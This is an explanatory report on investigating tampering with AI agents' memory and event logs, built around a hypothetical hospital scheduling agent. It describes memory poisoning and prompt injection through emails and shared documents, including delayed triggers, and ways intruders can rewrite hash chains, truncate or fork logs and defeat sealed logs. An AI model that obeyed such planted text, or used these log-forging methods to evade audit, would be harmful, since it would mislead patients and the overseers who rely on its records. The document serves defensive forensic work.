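# Checking an AI agent's memory and logs after suspected tampering, and the risk that the inspection itself spreads malicious code

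## What an examiner is asked to establish

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or sending a letter. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and most leave some record of what they did. When an agent starts doing harm, those notes and records are much of the evidence an investigator has, but whoever tampered with the agent may have tampered with them too.

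In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a scheduling agent that books appointments and posts referral letters to specialists. A clerk notices that letters for the cardiology clinic have been going to 14 Mill Lane, where there is no clinic. Nobody remembers changing the address. A contractor offers to come in that afternoon, connect a diagnostic laptop to the hospital's network and find out what happened. The hospital has to decide exactly what it wants the contractor to find out, and whether to let the laptop connect.

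### What an agent remembers

Agent memory is text or records that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. It sits outside the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed), so anyone who can open the right file or database can read it, and perhaps change it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe a memory system as a store, a function that writes to the store and a function that retrieves from it. The timing matters as well, and *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, puts it in two lines:

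$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t) \qquad\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before session $t$ starts, the retrieval step $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to select $c_t$, the saved material the model will read, from the previous session's memory $M_{t-1}$. When the session ends, the write step $U$ produces the new memory $M_t$ from the old memory and $\tau_t$, which is everything that happened in the session, including tool results and incoming documents. For example, the hospital's agent might read an email on Friday and save the line "cardiology referrals now go to 14 Mill Lane". When a user requests a referral letter on Monday, the retrieval step selects that line, and the agent puts the address on the envelope.

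What an examiner can see of an agent's memory depends on the form it takes. The simplest form is plain text, which anyone can read in a text editor. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) catalogues the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its memory mainly in plain text files. It has one file for each day and a curated file that the software inserts into the model's instructions.

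A vector database is harder to read. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. Retrieval then picks the passages whose lists are nearest to that of the request. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes this as judging relevance by geometric proximity. A question about the "heart clinic" can therefore bring up an entry about "cardiology", and an examiner cannot tell from reading an entry which requests would have fetched it. The passage and its numbers are also separate pieces of data, so if someone edits the passage, the old numbers remain until they are recomputed.

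*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a knowledge graph as nodes joined by edges. The cardiology clinic would be one node and its address another, with an edge between them. Someone who moved that edge to another address could redirect every letter without changing any text. Du (2026) reports in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that production systems mostly mix these forms.

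Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes by which an entry gets into an agent's memory store. A message may tell the agent to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may tell it to keep whatever seems useful. The agent may condense a conversation that has grown too long and save the summary. Or it may turn a finished job into a reusable procedure. The message dictates what is stored only on the first route. On the others the model uses its own judgement, and a summary may no longer contain the words that prompted it. Du adds that a well-designed memory also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. Because these changes are part of normal use, an examiner can't assume that a changed memory has been tampered with, and has to establish who or what changed it and by which route.

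### Editing the store, or getting the agent to do it

Direct tampering means changing stored memories or log entries by editing the files or database that hold them. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to save harmful content through its ordinary write process. Only direct tampering requires write access to the storage itself. *MemPoison* (2026) criticizes earlier research for assuming that attackers can write to the database, when in practice most can only talk to the agent. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who has no database access and instead plants text in web pages, emails, documents or tool outputs and waits for the agent to read it.

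Memory poisoning is related to prompt injection, in which someone hides text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. An ordinary injection has to be put in front of the model each time, whereas poisoning takes only one successful write to memory, because the agent later retrieves the text itself. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack with a further delay in its account of how it protects its office assistant's memory. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, the assistant updates its memory, and the attacker starts receiving the user's schedule.

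At the hospital, both methods could leave the same sentence about Mill Lane in the store, but the traces around it would differ. If someone used a database password at night to change the address, the stored text would not match anything the agent had written. If a stranger persuaded the agent by email to save the address, the store would match the agent's record of its own writing. There would have been no unauthorised edit, so a check for one would find nothing wrong.

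That contrast depends on having a record of what the agent wrote. Gruber and Hilgert show that an investigator can rebuild earlier versions of OpenClaw's memory files from the file operations in its session transcripts, but they warn that edits made outside the agent's own tools don't appear there. A memory with no matching write is therefore a good lead, but it doesn't establish an attack, because a clerk who corrected a postcode by hand would leave the same gap.

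### What the event log contains, and who writes it

An event log is the time-ordered record of what an agent did: inputs, retrievals, tool calls, approvals, results. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each entry. For one misdirected letter they would hold:

- the action the model proposed, with the address;
- the rules that the software checked it against, and the outcome;
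- the person who approved it, if anyone did;
- the command that actually ran;
- what changed as a result;
- the retrieved material and earlier tool outputs behind the action;
- the versions of the code in use;
- any other agent that had asked for the letter.

The field for retrieved material is the one the hospital needs most, because it ties a letter to a memory.

Published advice differs on whether a log should also hold the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy problems and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging. Gruber and Hilgert point out that even when an agent keeps its reasoning, the file contains only what the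 provider chose to release, which for some leading models is a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a model may act on a memory it never mentions. Reasoning text seems worth keeping, but only as a source of leads. From a line such as "using the saved clinic address", the contractor would know where to look first.

The harness, the code that runs the model and calls tools on its behalf, usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. If the harness is faulty or an intruder controls it, the log is unreliable.

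Other parties may have their own records. *FALC* (2026), a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, includes the request, usage and billing logs of the company that hosts the model. The hospital's postal service might have a list of the addresses it delivered to. These records are less detailed than the agent's log, but they are useful because other parties wrote them.

Someone who controls the machine that holds a log can do several things to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues list editing, deleting, reordering and showing divergent versions to different readers; an event may also never reach the log at all. In the hospital's case:

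- Edit: Friday's entry now contains the clinic's correct address.
- Delete: the entry for the stranger's email is gone.
- Reorder: a supervisor's approval now comes after the change of address, when really it came before.
- Show different versions: the hospital receives one history and its insurer another.
- Never record: the agent sent a letter and no entry was ever made.

Unlike deletion, a failure to record removes nothing, so inspecting the existing entries may not reveal a gap. Dai and colleagues also consider fabrication, which is adding an entry for something that did not happen.

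Evidence can also be lost without tampering. OpenClaw's clean-up routine runs early in start-up and deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so restarting the agent, which most people would try first, can destroy part of the evidence.

### Four separate questions

"Find out whether somebody hacked the agent" is too vague an instruction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. The hospital might ask about every referral letter sent since 1 March, and name the agent's log, the memory store and the postal service's list as the records. Its concern then divides into four questions that must be answered separately.

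An examiner is asked to establish whether the memories and log entries are still the same as when the agent or harness wrote them. Of the examiner's questions, this is the one best suited to mathematical checks.

The examiner is asked whether the records are complete, meaning that they contain every event they should. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues judge that email "undecidable" and note which record would have settled the question. The hospital should be ready to accept such a verdict, and should probably distrust a contractor who never gives one.

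An examiner is also asked whether the records are true. The line about Mill Lane may be exactly what the agent saved, unchanged since Friday, in a log with no gaps, and still be false, so somebody has to telephone the clinic to check it. Dai and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic seals on logs, which can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written but not that it was accurate to begin with.

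An examiner is asked to establish which record caused the harm. If an agent sent a letter to the wrong address, a false memory might have been in its store for weeks, but the agent might have taken the address from an outdated directory. Wang and colleagues treat dependence on a memory as counterfactual, meaning that the memory influenced the letter if the agent would have acted differently without it. A log showing that the agent retrieved the memory and then wrote the letter establishes only the order of those events. An examiner can test for influence with counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the incident with only that memory removed to see whether the harm still occurs.

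Replay is difficult because, according to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw does not keep the exact text originally given to the model, and the same inputs can produce different behaviour. A single replay that produces a correct address is therefore weak evidence. The contractor would need repeated runs both with and without the memory.

### Keeping the evidence fixed

All of this assumes that the evidence does not change while people examine it. Investigators of ordinary computers have long relied on hashes, forensic copies and chain of custody, and the same methods apply to an agent's files.

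A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one digit of a street number produces a completely different fingerprint, so two large files can be compared by their fingerprints alone. A hash can reveal a change only when compared with an earlier one. If the hospital takes its first hash of the memory store on Monday afternoon, it can detect changes made after that, but not changes made the previous Friday night. The earlier hash must also be stored where the intruder could not reach it, since anyone able to replace both the memory and its hash can make them match. Some logging systems compute hashes as entries are written, either in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before, or in a Merkle tree, which lets an examiner check one entry against a single value for a whole batch.

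A forensic copy is an accurate bit-for-bit reproduction whose integrity someone has verified with an accepted algorithm, according to a definition that the storage industry body SNIA takes from the US standards institute NIST. Verification usually means hashing the original and the copy and comparing the results. NIST's *Disk Imaging* entry specifies that such a copy includes free space and slack space, the unused areas of a disk where remnants of old files can survive. Dragging the agent's folder onto a memory stick makes what examiners call a logical copy, which may miss deleted data, according to NIST's *Logical Acquisition, Logical Copy* entry. The hospital may be looking for a deleted memory. If an outside company hosts the agent's memory, the hospital may have no disk to copy and will depend on whatever the company exports.

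Chain of custody is the paperwork that goes with the copy. NIST's *chain of custody* entry defines it as documenting each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), also applies the idea to equipment and systems. On that reading, the contractor's laptop needs a record of who had it last week and what they connected it to.

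### The examiner's access

An inspection tool is any hardware, software or AI model used to examine, diagnose or repair a system. At the hospital, the contractor's laptop must be able to read the agent's memory store, its logs and probably its configuration. This privileged access tends to include more than the examiner needs. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores access keys and login credentials for messaging accounts in the same directory as the memories and transcripts, so anyone who copies the whole directory as evidence also copies the keys and credentials.

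The hospital has not checked the programs on the contractor's laptop. If the laptop picked up malicious code at the contractor's last customer, that code enters the hospital's network with whatever rights the contractor has been given. The contractor may be honest and not know the code is there.

The evidence can also infect the contractor's laptop. Some saved files can run code when a program loads them, a weakness known as unsafe deserialisation, so opening them carelessly can compromise the laptop, which the contractor then takes to the next customer. If the contractor has an AI model read through the memories, the text that misled the hospital's agent may mislead that model too because, as Dash and colleagues explain, language models take in instructions and data as one stream with no structural boundary between them.

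Write access causes problems even without malicious code. Suppose the contractor connects a laptop on Monday, using an account that can change the memory store, and on Tuesday reports an altered entry. Unless the hospital made a verified copy before the contractor connected, it cannot rule out that the laptop altered the entry.

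## What cryptographic proofs guarantee about a log

A verified copy protects the hospital's evidence from the moment someone makes it. For anything earlier, the examiner depends on whatever protection the logging software added while the agent was running. Cryptographers have worked on that protection since the 1990s, and their mathematical proofs depend on assumptions. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes the usual ones, that nobody can forge a digital signature or find two different inputs with the same hash.

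Suppose the hospital's agent has written eight log entries:

1. Friday 09:02. A clerk asks the agent to go through the morning's email.
2. Friday 09:03. The agent reads an email from an unknown sender.
3. Friday 09:03. The agent saves a memory, "cardiology referrals now go to 14 Mill Lane".
4. Friday 11:40. The agent books an appointment.
5. Monday 08:55. A doctor requests a cardiology referral letter for a named patient.
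6. Monday 08:55. The agent retrieves the memory about Mill Lane.
7. Monday 08:56. A supervisor approves the letter.
8. Monday 08:57. The agent posts the letter to 14 Mill Lane.

### Hash chains

In an ordinary text file, anyone with write access can retype entry 3 and leave no trace in the file. A hash chain ties each entry to the ones before it. Write $x_i$ for the text of entry $i$, $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then

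$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,x_i)$$

where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The software stores $h_i$ beside entry $i$. Since $h_3$ goes into $h_4$, and $h_4$ into $h_5$, the last value $h_8$ depends on every character of all eight entries. An examiner checks the log by recomputing the values from the top. If a careless intruder changes the address in entry 3 and nothing else, the recomputed $h_3$ will differ from the stored one.

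A careful intruder changes entry 3 to $x_3'$ and then computes $h_3' = H(h_2\,\|\,x_3')$, $h_4' = H(h_3'\,\|\,x_4)$ and so on up to $h_8'$, overwriting the six old hashes. The formula contains no secret, so the intruder needs only the log, and the computation takes a tiny fraction of a second. When the examiner recomputes the chain, every hash matches. A plain hash chain stored only on the compromised machine therefore doesn't protect the log against an intruder who knows how the chain works.

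*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents in which each record includes a hash of the complete record before it. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who can modify all the later records can insert a false one. The draft recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate system and makes digital signatures optional. A hospital could therefore adopt the format without either precaution, leaving a hash chain that an intruder could rebuild.

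### Keys that the machine erases

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that software computes from data and a secret key, so that only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. But the logging software needs the key every time it writes an entry, so the key has to be on the machine, and an intruder who takes over the machine will find it.

Bellare and Yee's answer, in 1997, was to keep replacing the key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining the protection this gives, which rests on forward integrity: an intruder who takes over a machine cannot undetectably alter entries written before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out a complete logging system along these lines. It needs a trusted computer somewhere else, which in the hospital's case might belong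 to its auditors. The two computers begin by sharing a key $A_1$. For each entry $i$, the agent's machine computes

$$z_i=\mathrm{MAC}_{A_i}(h_i) \qquad\qquad A_{i+1}=H(A_i)$$

The logging machine stores the tag $z_i$ in the log and erases $A_i$. The next key, $A_{i+1}$, is a hash of $A_i$, and nobody can reverse a hash, so $A_{i+1}$ does not reveal $A_i$. The trusted computer still has $A_1$ and can compute any later key from it.

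Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 5. The only key there is $A_6$. Changing entry 3 would require a new tag made with $A_3$, which the machine erased on Friday. From entry 6 onwards, the intruder has every key and can write anything with a valid tag. Entries 1 to 5 are protected only if the machine erased their keys. Schneier and Kelsey note that if the intruder arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, that entry has no protection. A backup containing $A_2$ would be much worse, because the intruder could derive every later key from it.

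The examiner also has to check every tag. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, a visiting examiner goes through the hash chain and then asks the trusted computer to confirm only the last tag, because a valid tag on the last hash is supposed to authenticate everything before it. Ma and Tsudik found an attack that passes this check. The intruder who took over after entry 5 rewrites entry 3, recomputes the hashes from $h_3'$ to $h_8'$, leaves the old tags on entries 3 to 5, and makes valid new tags for entries 6 to 8. The chain is consistent and the last tag is valid, so the short check passes. Only a check of every tag exposes the forgery, because $z_3$ does not match $h_3'$. If the contractor reports that the log "verified", the hospital should ask whether all the tags were checked or just the last one.

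### Merkle trees

Going through a hash chain from the start is easy with eight entries, but Crosby and Wallach worked with a log of 80 million entries. Proving with a hash chain that one randomly chosen entry belonged to that log would have required 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype, which used a form of Merkle tree, needed about three kilobytes.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a log's entries in pairs until one hash remains. In a log of eight entries, let $L_i$ be the hash of entry $i$. The software hashes $L_1$ and $L_2$ together to get $L_{12}$, and does the same for the other pairs to get $L_{34}$, $L_{56}$ and $L_{78}$. It then hashes these in pairs to get $L_{1234}$ and $L_{5678}$, and hashes those two together to get the root, $R$.

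Now suppose the hospital's insurer already has $R$ and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The hospital sends entry 3 and three hashes, $L_4$, $L_{12}$ and $L_{5678}$. The insurer hashes entry 3 to get $L_3$ and works upwards:

$$L_{34}=H(L_3\,\|\,L_4) \qquad L_{1234}=H(L_{12}\,\|\,L_{34}) \qquad R=H(L_{1234}\,\|\,L_{5678})$$

If the result equals the root it already has, entry 3 is in the log, in exactly that form and position. The hospital does not have to send the text of the other seven entries. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,024 ($2^{10}$) entries needs ten hashes.

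The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Under its specification, RFC 9162 from the internet standards body IETF, the software puts one marker byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without the markers, someone could pass off the string $L_3\,\|\,L_4$ as an entry, because its hash would be $L_{34}$, which is in the tree.

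A Merkle tree also lets an examiner compare a log with its earlier state. On Friday evening the log had four entries and its root was $L_{1234}$. If the hospital sent that root to the insurer on Friday, then on Monday it only needs to send the new root $R$ and the hash $L_{5678}$. The insurer hashes Friday's root together with $L_{5678}$. If the result is $R$, the first four entries have not changed. RFC 9162 calls this a consistency proof, which takes at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1$ hashes for a log of $n$ entries. If someone had rewritten entry 3 over the weekend, the hospital could not produce a proof connecting Friday's root to the altered log.

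The tree contains no secret either, so an intruder can rebuild it with a false entry as easily as they could rebuild a chain. The insurer detects the change only because it has held a copy of the earlier root since Friday.

### Anchoring, truncation and forked histories

Anchoring means storing a log's latest hash where the log's operator cannot later change it. Sending the root to the insurer is a simple example. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing the hash in a newspaper. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes, so that an intruder would have to alter logs on several machines at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, though they consider write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit.

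An anchor can reveal that a log has changed, but it cannot restore the entries, because a hash does not contain them. No cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a file either. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires physical media that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted computer can send each entry there as it is written. Their scheme is interesting only where no such connection exists, as with smart cards that go online occasionally. A hospital's network is nearly always on, so sending copies elsewhere is probably its best protection, with self-replacing keys as a safeguard for when the connection fails.

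Copies and anchors matter most against truncation, which is deleting entries from the end of a log. Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 8 and deletes entries 6 to 8, which record the retrieval, the approval and the letter. Entries 1 to 5 still have valid hashes and tags, and none of them refers to later entries. The intruder cannot add a false entry 6, because that requires $A_6$ and the machine now holds $A_9$. But the examiner may think the agent did nothing after 08:55. Schneier and Kelsey rely on the trusted computer to notice that entries are missing. Ma and Tsudik object that it can do so only if it knows how many entries there should be, and since events arrive at irregular intervals, a period without entries is weak evidence of deletion. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* calls truncation one of the major difficulties in designing such logs.

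Ma and Tsudik's solution is a single combined tag for the whole log. Whenever the machine writes an entry, it folds the new tag into the combined one and erases the separate tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 8 finds one tag covering all eight entries and cannot remove the last three entries' tags from it. The check passes or fails for the whole log, so a failure does not identify the altered entry. The method also fails if an old combined tag remains in a backup, because an intruder could delete the last three entries and use the old tag for the first five.

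Anchoring deals with truncation more simply. If the insurer has recorded eight entries and root $R$, a log with five entries is obviously short. Entries written since the last anchor are still exposed, so a hospital that anchors every hour could lose up to an hour of its log without being able to prove the loss. Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency of contact with the trusted computer as a setting, which the designer chooses according to how often intrusions are likely.

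A forked history is harder to spot because neither version has a gap. A dishonest operator could keep two logs that share entries 1 and 2, then record the memory about Mill Lane in only one of them. It could show one log to the hospital and the other to the insurer. Each log has its own consistent chain, tree and root, so both sets of checks pass. The hospital and the insurer can detect the fraud only by comparing their roots and finding that they differ for the same number of entries. If the operator signed both roots, the signatures are strong evidence against it. RFC 9162 acknowledges that a dishonest operator can defeat its checks in this way and leaves the remedy outside its scope.

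Crosby and Wallach build the comparison of roots into their design. Anyone who adds an entry gets a signed root and immediately passes it to auditors, who demand consistency proofs between the roots they collect. Unlike forward integrity, the design doesn't assume that the machine was honest until an intruder arrived. It does require at least one honest auditor, and the auditors have to carry out the checks. A root gives no protection if the operator knows that nobody will ever check it.

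### Where the guarantees stop

None of these methods guarantees entries written after a takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. The examiner may not know when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey describe an intruder who breaks in without leaving an entry and, hours later, logs a phony attack. An examiner who took the phony attack for the real one would trust several hours of entries that the intruder could have written. The proofs establish that entries from before the takeover are as the machine wrote them. An anchor from Friday fixes what the log contained on Friday, but it doesn't rule out that the intruder was already there. The date of the takeover has to come from other evidence, such as login records on a different machine.

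An event that was never logged leaves no broken link. If the harness failed to log a letter that the agent posted at 08:58, the next event logged would become entry 9 and link to $h_8$, and every check would pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

Crosby and Wallach offer a narrower kind of completeness, which covers only entries that the software flags, for instance all memory writes. Every hash in the tree carries a label showing whether a flagged entry lies beneath it. If an examiner asks for all the memory writes in the eight-entry log, the operator returns entry 3 along with $L_4$, $L_{12}$ and $L_{5678}$, each labelled as having no memory write below. The labels go into the hashes further up, so the operator can't falsify one without changing the root. The examiner can therefore confirm that the operator has handed over every flagged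 entry in the log. A memory write that the software failed to flag, or never logged, would still be missing. To find a letter that was never logged, the examiner would need an outside record such as the postal service's list.

A proof also doesn't show that an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever submits events may submit garbage. If the software had mistaken a line in an email for the supervisor's approval and recorded it in entry 7, the entry would still have a valid hash, tag and inclusion proof. An entry's timestamp is only as accurate as the machine's clock, and Sharif recommends comparing it with timestamps from outside systems.

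### Rebuilding a memory store from its writes

Agent memory changes in normal use, so a hash that differs between Friday and Monday does not by itself show tampering. To check the store, the examiner has to know what it should contain now.

An event log can provide the answer if it records every write. Start from a trusted copy of the store, $M_0$, and let $w_1,\dots,w_k$ be the logged writes in order, including edits and deletions. Then the expected store is

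$$\widehat{M}_k = w_k(\cdots w_2(w_1(M_0))\cdots)$$

and the examiner compares $\widehat{M}_k$ with the store that is actually on the machine. Google describes a general version of this, a "verifiable log-backed map", which is a table of values that software derives from a log. A signed root for the table specifies how much of the log it covers. To confirm everything in such a structure, someone has to download the whole dataset, and Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to do that. A scheduling agent's memory is probably small enough for the hospital to rebuild it every night.

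Suppose the clinic's real address is 2 Park Street and the agent saved it in March. The wrong address could then have reached the store in either of these ways:

| | Direct tampering: someone edits the database on Friday night | Memory poisoning: an email persuades the agent on Friday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Last logged write about the clinic | March, 2 Park Street | Friday, 14 Mill Lane |
| Address in the rebuilt store | 2 Park Street | 14 Mill Lane |
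| Address in the actual store | 14 Mill Lane | 14 Mill Lane |
| Result of the comparison | Mismatch | Match |

The comparison detects direct tampering and identifies the altered memory. It does not detect memory poisoning, and stronger cryptography would not help, because the agent was authorised to write that memory. Judging whether the agent should have relied on the email requires assessing the content of the memory.

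The hospital could make part of that question checkable by requiring a named member of staff to approve any change of address. The examiner could then search the logged writes for address changes with no approval. This would catch the poisoned memory in entry 3, but it works only for the kinds of memory that someone thought to restrict, and an approval in the log may be false, as with entry 7. Even without such a rule, an examiner with an intact log can trace the poisoned memory to entry 3 and then look at what the agent had just read, which was the stranger's email in entry 2.

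Most logs don't contain enough information to rebuild a memory store. The log has to include the exact text that the agent saved, since a rerun of the model might word it differently. It also has to include automatic merging and deletion, or routine housekeeping will look like tampering. Manual edits, such as a clerk correcting a postcode, should go through a tool that logs them. In a vector database, the examiner has to compare the embeddings as well as the text, since someone who altered only the embeddings could make the agent retrieve a memory for the wrong requests. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and allows only their hashes. An examiner could use such a log to tell that a memory no longer matched what the agent had saved, but would need a separate archive to recover the original text.

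An intruder could also change the address on Sunday night and change it back at noon on Monday, after the letters had gone out. A comparison on Monday afternoon would show nothing wrong. The examiner can catch this only if the log records the text that each retrieval returned, so that they can compare entry 6 with the store as it should have been at 08:55. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can also add a false write to match their edit, so the hospital should make sure that no account able to edit the memory database can also write to the log.

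### Erasing personal data

Entry 5 contains a patient's name. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, but the hospital may also have a legal duty to keep its logs. If the hospital deletes entry 5, nobody can recompute $h_5$, and the deletion looks like tampering.

One option is to delete the text and keep the hash. $L_5$ stays in the Merkle tree, so the inclusion proofs for all the other entries still work. But people can guess what was hashed. If the deleted text was a ten-digit patient number, an ordinary computer could hash all ten billion possibilities in a few hours and find the one that matches. Sharif therefore tells organisations to look for personal data in their logs "even in hashed form". Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing makes guessing impractical, as long as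 the hospital deletes the random value together with the text.

Sharif's draft replaces an erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and backward link and adds the reason for the deletion. The next record's link no longer matches, so the tombstone also carries the original record's hash, and the checking software accepts the break. Because the next record's link covers the original record, no link covers the tombstone's contents. An intruder could therefore turn the entry for the stranger's email into a tombstone, give a patient's request as the reason, and still pass the check. The hospital could close this loophole by logging every erasure as a new entry at the end of the chain, with the name of whoever approved it, and anchoring the result. A tombstone with no such entry would then be grounds for suspicion.

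Crosby and Wallach's labels also let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and then prove that it deleted nothing else. The kinds of label are fixed when the log begins, so this works better for expiry dates than for unforeseen deletion requests.

The hospital could instead encrypt each entry with a separate key, put only the encrypted text into the hash chain, and destroy the key when a patient asks for erasure. Schneier and Kelsey also compute their chain over encrypted text, so someone can check it without being able to read the entries. But their keys would not work for erasure, because the trusted computer can derive them all again from the starting key. The per-event keys in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system have the same problem, because they all come from one master secret. For erasure to work, each key must be random and the hospital must be able to destroy every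 copy.

Destroying keys also works with write-once storage, where the hospital cannot remove an entry but can make it unreadable. Whether a regulator would accept that as erasure is a legal question. The examiner will still be able to tell from the chain that an entry stood between entries 4 and 6, but not which patient the letter was about.

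## Experiments on event logs

A proof covers a logging system as specified, but the hospital's contractor has to rely on an installed program. Experiments can test whether working programs detect an altered log. They can also test whether an unaltered log can show that an agent acted on a poisoned memory, which the proofs don't cover.

### Tampering with a test log

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their Agent Flight Recorder in five stages. They began with plain text records, switched to their eight-field format, and then added a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and finally anchoring on a public blockchain. At each stage they tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The table shows the share of tampering attempts that the checking software detected.

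| Attack | Plain records | Eight fields | Hash chain added | Merkle tree added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The software raised no false alarms at any stage. The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains its hash.

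Judging by the 90% figures, the simulated intruder was careless and did not recompute the later hashes. The fork test is closer to what a careful intruder would do, because the researchers recorded a second history that was consistent from start to finish. Every stage without anchoring failed that test completely. A hospital worried about a competent intruder should probably assume that the results in the other three rows would look like those in the bottom row.

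Each attack ran once at each of the ten positions. More positions would probably give the same scores, since a hash either matches or it doesn't. But the tests can't rule out mistakes in parts of the program that the simulated attacks never touched.

Recording an event with the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe them as overhead. In their own measurements, plain records took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Both 27 and 48 microseconds are tiny compared with the time an agent spends querying a database. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because the software builds the tree and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch.

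To check the timings on real work, the researchers replayed five traces, with 38 events in all, from a coding agent called SWE-agent. They did not tamper with these traces, so the detection rates come entirely from artificial logs. The traces also contained no human approvals or tasks passed between agents, two of the things a hospital would most want to look up.

The researchers estimated the price of anchoring by measuring how much computation each of 100 transactions used on a test blockchain, then multiplying by assumed fees. With one anchor for every 100 events, 100,000 events need 1,000 anchors, which would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring after every ten events would raise the cost on the cheap network to $22.95. At one event per second, it would leave only the last ten seconds of the log exposed. Cost is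 therefore unlikely to stop a hospital from anchoring its agent's log.

The eight fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search on the named field returned only the relevant match. The researchers invented both the incident and the questions, so an investigator with a real case might gain less.

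These scores don't cover events that never reached the recorder, because completeness is explicitly not a goal of the system. The software can detect a missing batch but not a missing event within a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, not yet built, that would route all tool calls through a gateway running in a protected part of the processor, which can prove to outsiders exactly what code it is running. An insurer could then confirm that nobody had switched the recording off, but an action that bypassed the gateway would still leave no entry.

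### A sealed log that accepted forgeries

Many Linux distributions install systemd, a collection of basic system software, by default. Its logging program, journald, can make its log tamper-evident. An administrator who turns on sealing stores a verification key on another machine. Journald then seals the log at regular intervals, for example every 15 minutes, and replaces its sealing key each time. The method comes from published cryptographic research by Marson and Poettering, and it lets an examiner compute the key for any interval without computing all the earlier ones.

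Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, analysed the program itself and found three ways to defeat it. Each has had an entry since 2023 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities:

- An intruder can change past events in a sealed log and adjust the file so that the integrity check shows no error, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023).
- Launchpad's *CVE 2023-31438* describes an intruder who truncates a sealed log and then resumes sealing, again with no error.
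- An intruder can modify a sealed log so that some views leave out messages that are still in it, as NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* records.

The first of these removes all the benefit of sealing. The hidden messages are a subtler problem, because examiners rarely read a whole log. If the contractor asks only for entries from the scheduling agent, the list could omit the entry for the Mill Lane memory even though the file still contains it.

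Dörre and Ottenhues trace the flaws to the lack of a precise definition of what sealing should guarantee in journald, rather than to the underlying theory or a simple programming slip. The theory covered the keys and the seals, but journald uses them inside a larger program that also has to handle interruptions, clock times and filtered views. The only guarantee in the manual was that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". Dörre and Ottenhues wrote a precise definition, then wrote attack programs that violated this definition on the real software.

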